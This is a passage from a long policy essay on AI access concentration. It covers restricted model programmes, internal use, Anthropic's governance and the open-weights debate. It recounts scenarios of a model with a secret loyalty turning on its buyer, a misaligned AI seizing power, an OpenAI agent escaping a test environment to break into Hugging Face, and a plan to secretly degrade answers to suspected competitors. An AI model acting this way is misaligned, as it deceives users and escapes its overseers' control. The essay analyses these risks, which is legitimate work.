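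These conditions are fairly precise about how an approved organisation must behave, but much vaguer about how to get approved. For example, Google runs background checks on an applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". A company that sells hacking tools to police forces could not tell from that phrase whether it would pass. Independent researchers cannot apply to Google's scheme because it is for organisations, but OpenAI's accepts individuals.

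Neither Anthropic's Glasswing announcement nor OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5.6 preview describes a way for rejected organisations to appeal. Google DeepMind promises a response only to "eligible partners who meet our criteria". A rejected applicant could presumably reapply, but the same company would judge the new application.

The government's order was the harshest restriction of the year, but people had a clearer way to contest it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have it struck down, partly on the ground that officials had exceeded their legal authority, as Mayer Brown reports. A company that declines a customer usually faces no such challenge. The lawsuit was awkward to start because the government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and eighteen days gave a court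 very little time to act.

### Models that only employees use

Outsiders can at least ask about a list of approved customers, but the developer's staff may have used a model for months before any customer gets access.

For Mythos Preview, the table counts nine weeks from Anthropic's announcement to the release of Fable 5, but Anthropic's staff had started using an early version on 24 February, 15 weeks before that release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was referring to Anthropic's lead in the market, but its employees could still use the model during those months.

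Companies have also used unreleased models for mathematics. In October 2026 the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof that overturned a standard assumption about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. OpenAI likewise got mathematical results from an internal version of Astra before releasing the model. Anyone can read a published proof, much as Weinberg's customers would have received the electricity from his guarded reactors, but people outside the company generally can't choose which problems the model works on.

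The most valuable of those problems may be how to build the next model. If an internal model speeds up that work, a 15-week lead can help a developer gain its next lead, and that advantage won't show up in a list of approved customers. Most of the available evidence comes from the developers themselves, so it is hard to say how large the effect was in 2026.

Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. CyberScoop reports that outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, now work within the company with "employee-like access" to its models. Outsiders had already tested models before release. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Because the new evaluators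 work inside the company, they may also see how staff use a model before the company has decided whether to release it.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. Even if the wait had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, Anthropic's researchers would have had 13 weeks with the model before the public got Fable 5.

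### A lasting elite or a series of delays?

Restrictions on general-purpose models in 2026 look mostly like delays. GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days and Carbon after about two weeks, and Fable 5 returned to the public after less than three weeks. The longest completed wait was nine weeks from the announcement, for a public model in the class of Mythos Preview.

Competition helped keep the waits short. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. Sol was on general sale 13 weeks after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too risky for general release. Sol's safeguards block much of the offensive work that ExploitBench measures, but people who wanted a very strong model for other purposes no longer needed Anthropic's permission.

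They did not need an unusual amount of money either. In November, Carbon cost developers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of the price of Mythos Preview in April. This introductory price was due to double in December, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available*.

Restrictions on hacking skills have lasted longer. All three companies still reserve some of these skills for approved users, and nothing in their announcements suggests that they expect to stop. The approved group has grown from some 50 organisations in April to hundreds of partners at Google and thousands of individuals in OpenAI's plans. It now resembles a licensed profession more than a closed elite. Like pharmacists, approved users can handle things that the public cannot buy freely, but unlike pharmacists, they are chosen by the companies that make the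 product.

Short delays can still give early users a lasting advantage if they keep recurring. Three competing developers released Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Carbon to selected users first, so this is now a common way to introduce a flagship model. It isn't yet universal, since Anthropic released Fable 5 directly to the public. No single group got early access to everything, because each developer had its own list and the government had another. But a bank or security company in several of these programmes may spend much of the year with a model its smaller competitors lack.

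The pause that Amodei announced on 30 November is the best reason to treat this judgement as tentative. The earlier delays were short partly because the developers soon had safeguards they considered good enough, or found that officials were satisfied. This time Anthropic says its filters have fallen behind its models, and it has not said when they should catch up.

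## What could go wrong if a small trusted group holds the best AI?

The nine-week wait for Fable 5 probably did few people much harm, but those who worry about a priesthood have longer restrictions and stronger models in mind. They have several different fears, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others. The trusted group might grow rich at everyone else's expense, or use its AI to seize political power. It might also make bad judgements that nobody outside can correct, or lose the system to a thief, a bug or a government.

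### Economic dependence

Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, recalls the hobbyists in Levy's book who wanted small, cheap computers to replace IBM's giant machines. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, writes that the essay speaks for neither. He shares the hobbyists' hopes but notes that the best AI systems keep getting bigger, because models get smarter as developers add computing power, data and electricity. The few organisations that can afford such systems might then capture all the economic value from them.

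In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, compares AI to railways and electricity. Businesses that depend on such a resource have to accept its owner's terms. Any university can pay for Fable 5.2, but its researchers can't inspect the model's weights or afford to train a rival. Konwinski goes too far in saying that universities are "essentially unable" to reach the systems that grew out of their own research.

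The value of early access depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a company's productivity rises in step with the best model it can use. If new models raise productivity by 20% a year, a company that gets each one nine weeks early will be about 3% ahead of its competitors, because 1.2 to the power of 9/52 is 1.03. If they raise it tenfold each year, the lead is 49%. A delay that hardly mattered in 2026 could therefore matter a great deal later, even if it gets no longer.

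The best evidence for dependence so far is that American enterprises get most of the AI in their own software from three providers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. But he also gives its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which is lower than one would expect from a business that can dictate its terms. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company that spends heavily to grow can have thin margins and market power at once. Prices have also fallen sharply since Mythos Preview.

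Competition is a good answer to this concern as long as developers make their money by selling access. It offers little protection against a developer that keeps its best model and uses it to compete with its own customers or to build the next model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If that is right, a developer may gain more from using a frontier model to improve AI than from selling access to it.

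### Political power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, studies how people might use AI to seize power, whereas much of the writing about AI takeover concerns systems that seize it for themselves. He discusses the subject in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the full argument, which starts from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone.

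A would-be dictator needs soldiers to hold the capital, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the power stations going, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991 hardline Soviet leaders sent tanks into Moscow, but the commandos they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Leaders know this can happen, so the need for cooperation restrains them even when nobody refuses.

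If AI can do all of these jobs, the leader doesn't have to win anyone over. He can copy an AI worker as often as his hardware allows, and it may carry out an illegal order unless someone has trained it to refuse. One person who controlled enough of these systems could do what used to take thousands of willing people. Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen even in an established democracy.

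"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could seize power. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty. The model could then pass the army's security tests and later turn against the government that bought it. Or a few insiders could have sole access to AI with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design and strategy, and use it to build up their power until a coup became feasible.

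Restricting access mainly adds to the danger from insiders who alone can use the strongest AI. Selling the AI more widely would not remove a secret loyalty built into it, and might spread that loyalty to more armies and ministries.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public got a comparable model, which shows that insiders can have sole use of a powerful system for a while, but not that they could have used it for political ends. Such a coup also depends on AI being able to replace a state's human staff, which is still a forecast. Replacing soldiers is probably further off than replacing officials, because soldiers' work is physical.

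The best reply is that no single group yet holds all the power over AI. When Anthropic and the US government disagreed over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the company could refuse, roughly as the commandos in Moscow had. A government that had trained the model itself would not have needed a company's agreement. But the government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so refusing had serious consequences. This check also disappears if a developer and a government want the same thing.

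Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Almost all of this could be done while keeping a model from the general public, including the teenager in the Dossier article, though courts, legislatures and rival agencies would need access.

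A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, and can't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. An attempted human coup would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take over for itself. On this view, a trusted group that turned bad and tried to seize power might not end up in charge.

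### Unchecked judgement

When a developer withholds a model because it says the model is dangerous, outsiders can test that claim only if they can run the model. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models to answer the government's order in June. Outsiders could repeat the test on the weaker models but not on Fable 5, which nobody could use by then.

Konwinski gives a smaller example that I think bears more directly on trust.

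By his account, Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly degrade some answers when a customer appeared to be using the model to train a competing one. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed course. A researcher who is openly refused can go elsewhere, but one who is secretly given worse answers gets bad results with no reason to suspect them.

Anthropic presumably chose secrecy because competitors who know they have been caught will change their methods. The reversal also suggests that outside criticism works, at least once outsiders find out what to criticise. Konwinski thinks the company's real mistake was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", so he would presumably object even if the policy had been a good one.

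He argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, where many people can challenge assumptions and find mistakes. These examples are awkward for his argument because doctors and pilots need licences. He proposes a research commons rather than openness at all costs. Scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, though he concedes that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories.

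The trusted group may also mistake its own values for everyone's. Barak discusses an essay in which Amodei suggests, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day hand out resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. Barak thinks this looks rather like a benevolent dictator. He warns that fear of a terrible outcome leads people to think the good guys must win and therefore be in charge.

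Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real. He writes that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but that in hindsight the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He therefore wants developers to invest in safeguards and measure both the risks and how well the safeguards work, rather than aim for perfect safety. This is sensible advice about hacking and fraud, where society can absorb a mistake and tighten the rules afterwards. It is harder to apply to an engineered pandemic, because developers might discover that they had underestimated the risk only after a pandemic had begun.

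Barak wrote the essay after a discussion with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it argued against making such restrictions the norm. Altman has a commercial interest in that position because OpenAI loses sales while a model waits for approval. OpenAI also keeps its own list of approved users for cybersecurity work. The argument against restricted access therefore comes from inside the group that critics call a priesthood, though it may still be correct.

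### Single points of failure

If everyone depends on one group for the best AI, any disruption to that group affects everyone. On 12 June, a single letter from the US government cut off every customer in the world from Anthropic's Fable 5. The damage was limited because customers could switch to other companies' models. It would have been much worse if Anthropic had been the only supplier.

A flaw that one developer's testing misses also reaches everyone who relies on the model. Several developers failed to contain their own systems during 2026.

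Restricting a model makes it more valuable to a thief, because few others have it, even among the people who would have to defend against it. But spreading the weights among more guardians gives thieves more places to try. If each guardian has a 5% chance of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 5% with one guardian and about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with five independent guardians.

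Having several suppliers instead of one raises the risk of a leak but lowers the risk of losing access altogether. If each of five suppliers has a 5% chance of going offline in a given year, the chance that all five do so is about one in three million. That figure is far too optimistic for AI, because it is calculated as if the suppliers fail independently, and a single US government order could shut down every American developer at once.

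### Licences, courts and boards

Someone who defends a trusted group can accept most of this and still argue that any alternative also leaves the decision to some group. A developer who publishes a model's weights, for example, is making a choice on behalf of everyone the model might later harm.

Societies also license the users of many dangerous things. American laboratories that want to work with anthrax must register with the federal government, and the FBI checks their staff. Licensing doesn't stop every insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, but hardly anyone concluded from this that the public should be allowed to buy anthrax. The comparison supports restricted access fairly well, but it gives much less support to the way AI companies restrict access, because the agencies that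 register laboratories don't sell anthrax or compete with the applicants.

Defenders also argue that companies answer to the law, their customers and their boards. Courts can enforce contracts and statutes, but no general rule requires a developer to serve everyone who applies. While several developers compete, customers can put pressure on one by moving to another, but an applicant it has turned away can't.

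Boards have a mixed record at best. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits, which was supposed to let them put safety first, and in November 2023 they fired Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. Whether or not they were right to fire him, the directors had the legal power to do it but could not prevent his return.

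OpenAI has since reorganised under an agreement with state attorneys general. A scholar told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change that agreement should the company's structure get in the way of going public. He considered Anthropic's arrangement the better model, though not because it had resolved the tension between mission and investors.

### Who controls Anthropic?

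Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), divides the company's stock into five classes with very different voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters, with at most 49.9% of the total |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors whom the trust does not elect |
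| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Anthropic designed its trust so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, which should reassure people who worry about profit. The trustees don't run the business or set its strategy, but they can replace most of the directors who do. Four of the five trustee seats are filled: by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees choose their own successors (loops,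 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), and the agreement that governs the trust isn't public.

The trust also had a majority of the board's seats but not of its sitting directors. Loops lists seven seats in early October, before the share sale. Four were for the trust's directors, but one of those was vacant, which left three directors from the trust and three others. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

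The founders' share gives them the final word on most other things. A majority of the seven founders decides how the share votes, so any four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't agree, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still keep this power. They have pledged to give away 80%. That weakens their financial motive to misuse control, but they would also lose less money if they used it badly.

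The arrangement can outlast any one founder. It begins to end when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, on the final prospectus, describes a further 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back. Other events can also end the arrangement, such as the founders' company dissolving. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it slow to replace.

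Anthropic can change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the most important feature of the structure is who can force a change. In 2023 the lawyers who drafted the trust described a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of stockholders amend it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted Anthropic's own statement that this would not need the trustees' consent. By October 2026, loops could find no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

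If he is right, the structure does much more to protect Anthropic from outside investors than to restrain Anthropic itself. Suppose the trust's directors wanted to stop a profitable model that the founders and staff wanted to release. The founders and staff would have the power to overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable equity, sided with Sam Altman against the board that fired him in 2023, and Anthropic's staff might likewise side against the trust.

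These arrangements do even less for a security researcher whom Anthropic has refused access. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But Delaware law lets only stockholders with a minimum holding sue to enforce that duty. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so the researcher would need to own that much stock to sue.

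## How are open weights supposed to keep AI out of a few hands?

People who favour open weights want a powerful company's behaviour to matter less, whereas trusts and boards can at best make the company behave well. Once someone has downloaded a strong model, its developer can't turn them away or secretly give them worse answers.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Open-weight models stay close enough to the frontier to matter.
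2. People outside the big developers can run and adapt them.
3. Their supply does not depend on the would-be gatekeepers.
4. Releasing them widely does less harm than leaving AI concentrated.

Advocates rarely spell out all four assumptions, but the argument fails if any one is false. Suppose Anthropic rejects a small hospital that wants to use Mythos to look for flaws in its own software, and the hospital downloads an open-weight model instead. If open models are far behind, this one will miss flaws that Mythos would have caught. If running it takes machines and staff that the hospital can't afford, the hospital can't use it. If the publisher stops releasing weights, the hospital will soon be defending itself with an outdated model. And if a ransomware gang benefits more from the same model than the hospital does, the hospital no longer needs Anthropic's approval but is less safe than before.

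If the four premises were independent and each 80% likely, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance of being right (0.8⁴). But they aren't really independent. The closer an open model comes to the frontier, the more it helps both the hospital and the gang. Strong models also tend to be large, which makes them harder to run.

### OpenAI's founding argument and its reversal

In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, they and a group of researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding announcement that it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and that it would strongly encourage its researchers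 to publish and would share any patents with the world.

The original wording was apparently more cautious. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces a press release with the phrase "as is possible safely", and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely".

The founders also thought that spreading AI would make it safer. Levy, who had described the IBM priesthood in *Hackers*, asked them whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

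Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quoted that interview six days after the launch and disagreed with it. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. He argued that if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can switch the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing it, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used.

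Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond humans in perhaps a month. Many AIs would then have little time to balance one another, and people might not control any of them. He thought this risk was far too great to accept in order to prevent a monopoly. He also pointed out that people had once been terrified of Microsoft's dominance, but Apple and Google then outcompeted it.

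On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email that linked to Alexander's post and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour, according to the email text that sdan (2024) posted on GitHub. Sutskever largely accepted Alexander's objection. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. As AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, though sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk's whole reply was "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange during a legal dispute with him.

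In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged that more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but that its later strategic effects were complex.

OpenAI had financial reasons to change course as well. By its own account, it realised in early 2017 that building human-level AI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year, far more than its leaders thought a non-profit could raise. Openness can also strengthen whoever already has the most computing power. According to an email that Musk forwarded in February 2018, if OpenAI couldn't match Google's computing power, publishing its research might help Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

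The importance of computing power later changed Alexander's view too, but in the other direction. His August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, explains that he and other early critics had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who got them to become their own frontier laboratory. But progress turned out to depend on enormous training runs, so people who hold a model's weights "can use it but not improve upon it". The medical laboratory, likewise, could use GLM-5.2 but not improve it.

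Alexander is now neutral about open weights. He says they are the only way users can truly own an AI, which might make the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". His fears about open weights eased because people who own an open-weight model have to wait for somebody else to publish a better one, but that dependence also limits what open weights can do about a priesthood. He also doubts that open weights will stay available, because he expects governments to panic and ban them after the first serious disaster.

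### What the companies signed

The July 2026 letter that Anthropic did not sign sets out the industry's case. Nvidia's 24 July version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

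The letter's main premise is that outsiders can run and adapt the models. A startup or university could then build on an advanced model without training one from scratch or being locked in to one provider.

The signatories claim less about how close open models are to the frontier. They want organisations to reserve the most powerful models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. This is sensible advice for a company with routine work, such as sorting invoices, but it doesn't address the priesthood concern, which is mainly about who gets to work on the frontier problems.

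On safety, the signatories admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Amodei answered that broad access seemed at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

The letter also defends distillation, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls its one surprising note. Distillation matters to the premise about supply because, if open models owe much of their skill to the answers of closed ones, closed developers are partly supplying their own competition and could try to stop. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, says open developers would then be "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", though he notes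 that some people doubt the recent accusations. Artzi is a Cornell professor whose research depends on open models, and he also works for Google DeepMind.

Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run the models. Artzi says Nvidia is also safer with many small customers, because none of them can afford to design its own chips. Replit, which builds a programming service on other companies' models, benefits when those models are cheap. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Anthropic's absence also fits its interests, since it sells access to closed models.

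But so do OpenAI and Google, and both signed the letter after its first version came out. On the day of the letter, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was "notably absent" and had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. Its name was on the list four days later. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, and Forlini suspects it was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer.

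Signing the letter also doesn't commit the two companies to releasing any models. Its signatories ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to help startups and researchers get computing power. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide, because OpenAI also supported building tools to slow AI development in an emergency. The two signatures are therefore good evidence that even closed developers opposed a ban, but they give little reason to expect those developers to release strong open models themselves.

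### Safety through a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relies mainly on the premise that spreading AI is safer than concentrating it. He made the case in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026. He asks whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or a tool for everyone (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He published a much longer version, *The Future is for Everyone*, through Meta on 10 August.

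In the longer essay, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Likewise, one person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to fix their systems. He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone because people's values conflict, so safety has to come from many people and institutions checking one another. Altman told Levy something similar in 2015.

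Zuckerberg relies on equal access, but he also expects the defenders of society to have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, more advanced models. He wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that officials can repair critical systems before the models are released. This would give the government privileged early access, although he wants it to delay the release to everyone else as little as possible.

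Open weights also play a smaller part in his plan than one might expect. His main promise is a personal agent for billions of people, with a free version and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Meta would still run the service, even if it kept its promise of a private mode it could not look into. The agent would satisfy the teenager in the Dossier article, who wants a tutor, but it would not give him the weights.

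Meta has also reversed itself twice on releasing open models, so relying on it for a steady supply is risky. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open source would keep power from collecting in a few companies. A year later he wrote that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). The August 2026 essay promises to resume releasing "some" open models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered both the essay and the release of one such model, Muse Glimmer.

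The hardest case for Zuckerberg's theory, which he acknowledges, is an AI that improves itself. Such an AI might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same hardware, and so become more powerful than everyone else's AI combined. He proposes that Meta, other frontier developers and cloud companies together build enough computing power to keep up, and commit most of it to ordinary people's goals. Downloaded weights would help little in this case, and the public would have to trust a few very large companies to keep that commitment.

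Zuckerberg has commercial interests in this debate. PPC Land points out that his essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. A company with that income can afford to give models away, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need to sell access to theirs. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that Zuckerberg's policy proposals all suit Meta. Legal protection for distillation, for example, would let Meta train on the outputs of competitors' stronger models.

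Platformer's more serious objection is that Zuckerberg never explains how a balance of power would cope with a harm that society can't correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg proposes to adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerge, but that works only if the first ones do little damage. Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something so much smarter than people. Giving everyone an agent does not solve that problem, which Alexander had raised in 2015.

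### Owning the tools

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the website where people share most open-weight models. In 2023 he told Time that the biggest risk was concentrating "power and understanding" in the hands of a few. In Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, he argues that open models let everyone examine and regulate the technology instead of taking a handful of laboratories at their word. With public weights, outsiders could have repeated Anthropic's tests on Fable 5 in June, but they still would not have known how Anthropic trained it.

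In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Delangue's company, Hugging Face. Delangue said the company fought back with Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model, according to HotNews.ro's *Directorul primei companii atacate de o AI afirmă că China câștigă cursa*. A firm outside the big developers could thus run a useful model in an emergency without asking to join a list of approved users.

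That model is Chinese, which affects who controls the supply of open models. Delangue thinks China clearly dominates open models and said he would not be surprised if it led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. If so, Anthropic and the US government could not cut off the supply by themselves, though Chinese companies and officials could.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also lost much of their share of model downloads to Chinese companies, community groups and unaffiliated developers, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). The paper covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, and several of its authors work at Hugging Face. Download counts show whose models people download, but not how capable those models are or whether anyone keeps using them.

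Delangue has an obvious stake in open models, since Hugging Face depends on people sharing them. The company earns more than $100 million a year, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. It turned down another $500 million from Nvidia because it didn't want one investor to be able to sway its decisions, so he seems to take concentration seriously in his own business too. But a website that hosts so many of the world's open models is itself a potential gatekeeper, even if people who already have copies can share them elsewhere.

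Ben Brooks worries most about the gap between open models and the strongest closed ones. Brooks formerly led public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its open image models. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), describes a consensus forming among American developers to publish weaker models and keep the best ones closed. For example, OpenAI released an open model called GPT-OSS in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which is stronger and closed. Brooks warns that if this continues, the result will be "digital feudalism", in which everyone depends on a few companies for a technology they can't inspect or adapt.

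There is good evidence that outsiders adapt models when they can. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Many of these may be minor variations, but no company could have produced such a range by itself.

On safety, Brooks puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. When he wrote, he could say that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Seven months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, largely because of its hacking capabilities. Someone could accept his standard for restriction and still conclude that some models now meet it. He would also accept compulsory outside testing before release if necessary,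 which is close to what Amodei wants. They differ mainly over what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

Brooks is least confident about the supply of open models. He concedes that if progress keeps depending on scale, only a few rich firms will be able to train frontier models, and perhaps only those with another lucrative business will give them away, possibly "only for a time". Artzi explains that open-source software offers little reassurance because volunteers can write it in their own time, whereas training a model also takes hardware and electricity that somebody has to pay for. Brooks would still rather promote openness at the frontier than accept an economy in which people "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

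## How far behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

The case for open weights depends on downloadable models staying close to the frontier. In 2026 they trailed it by a few months, though estimates range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ mainly because testers chose different tasks, and partly because they used different rules for deciding when one model had caught up with another.

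### How to measure a lag

An open model's capability lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, it scored about as well as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 103 days earlier, on 5 March. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models this way, lists GLM-5.2 as 3.4 months behind.

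A lag of 3.4 months means that open models have now matched a closed model of that age. It doesn't predict how long they will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model and drops when one arrives, so an estimate based only on release days will be lower than an average over the whole year.

### Tests of general ability

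Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated that the average gap since January was four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

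For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch's researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier had not been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which gives open models the benefit of the doubt. When they instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind under the stricter rule.

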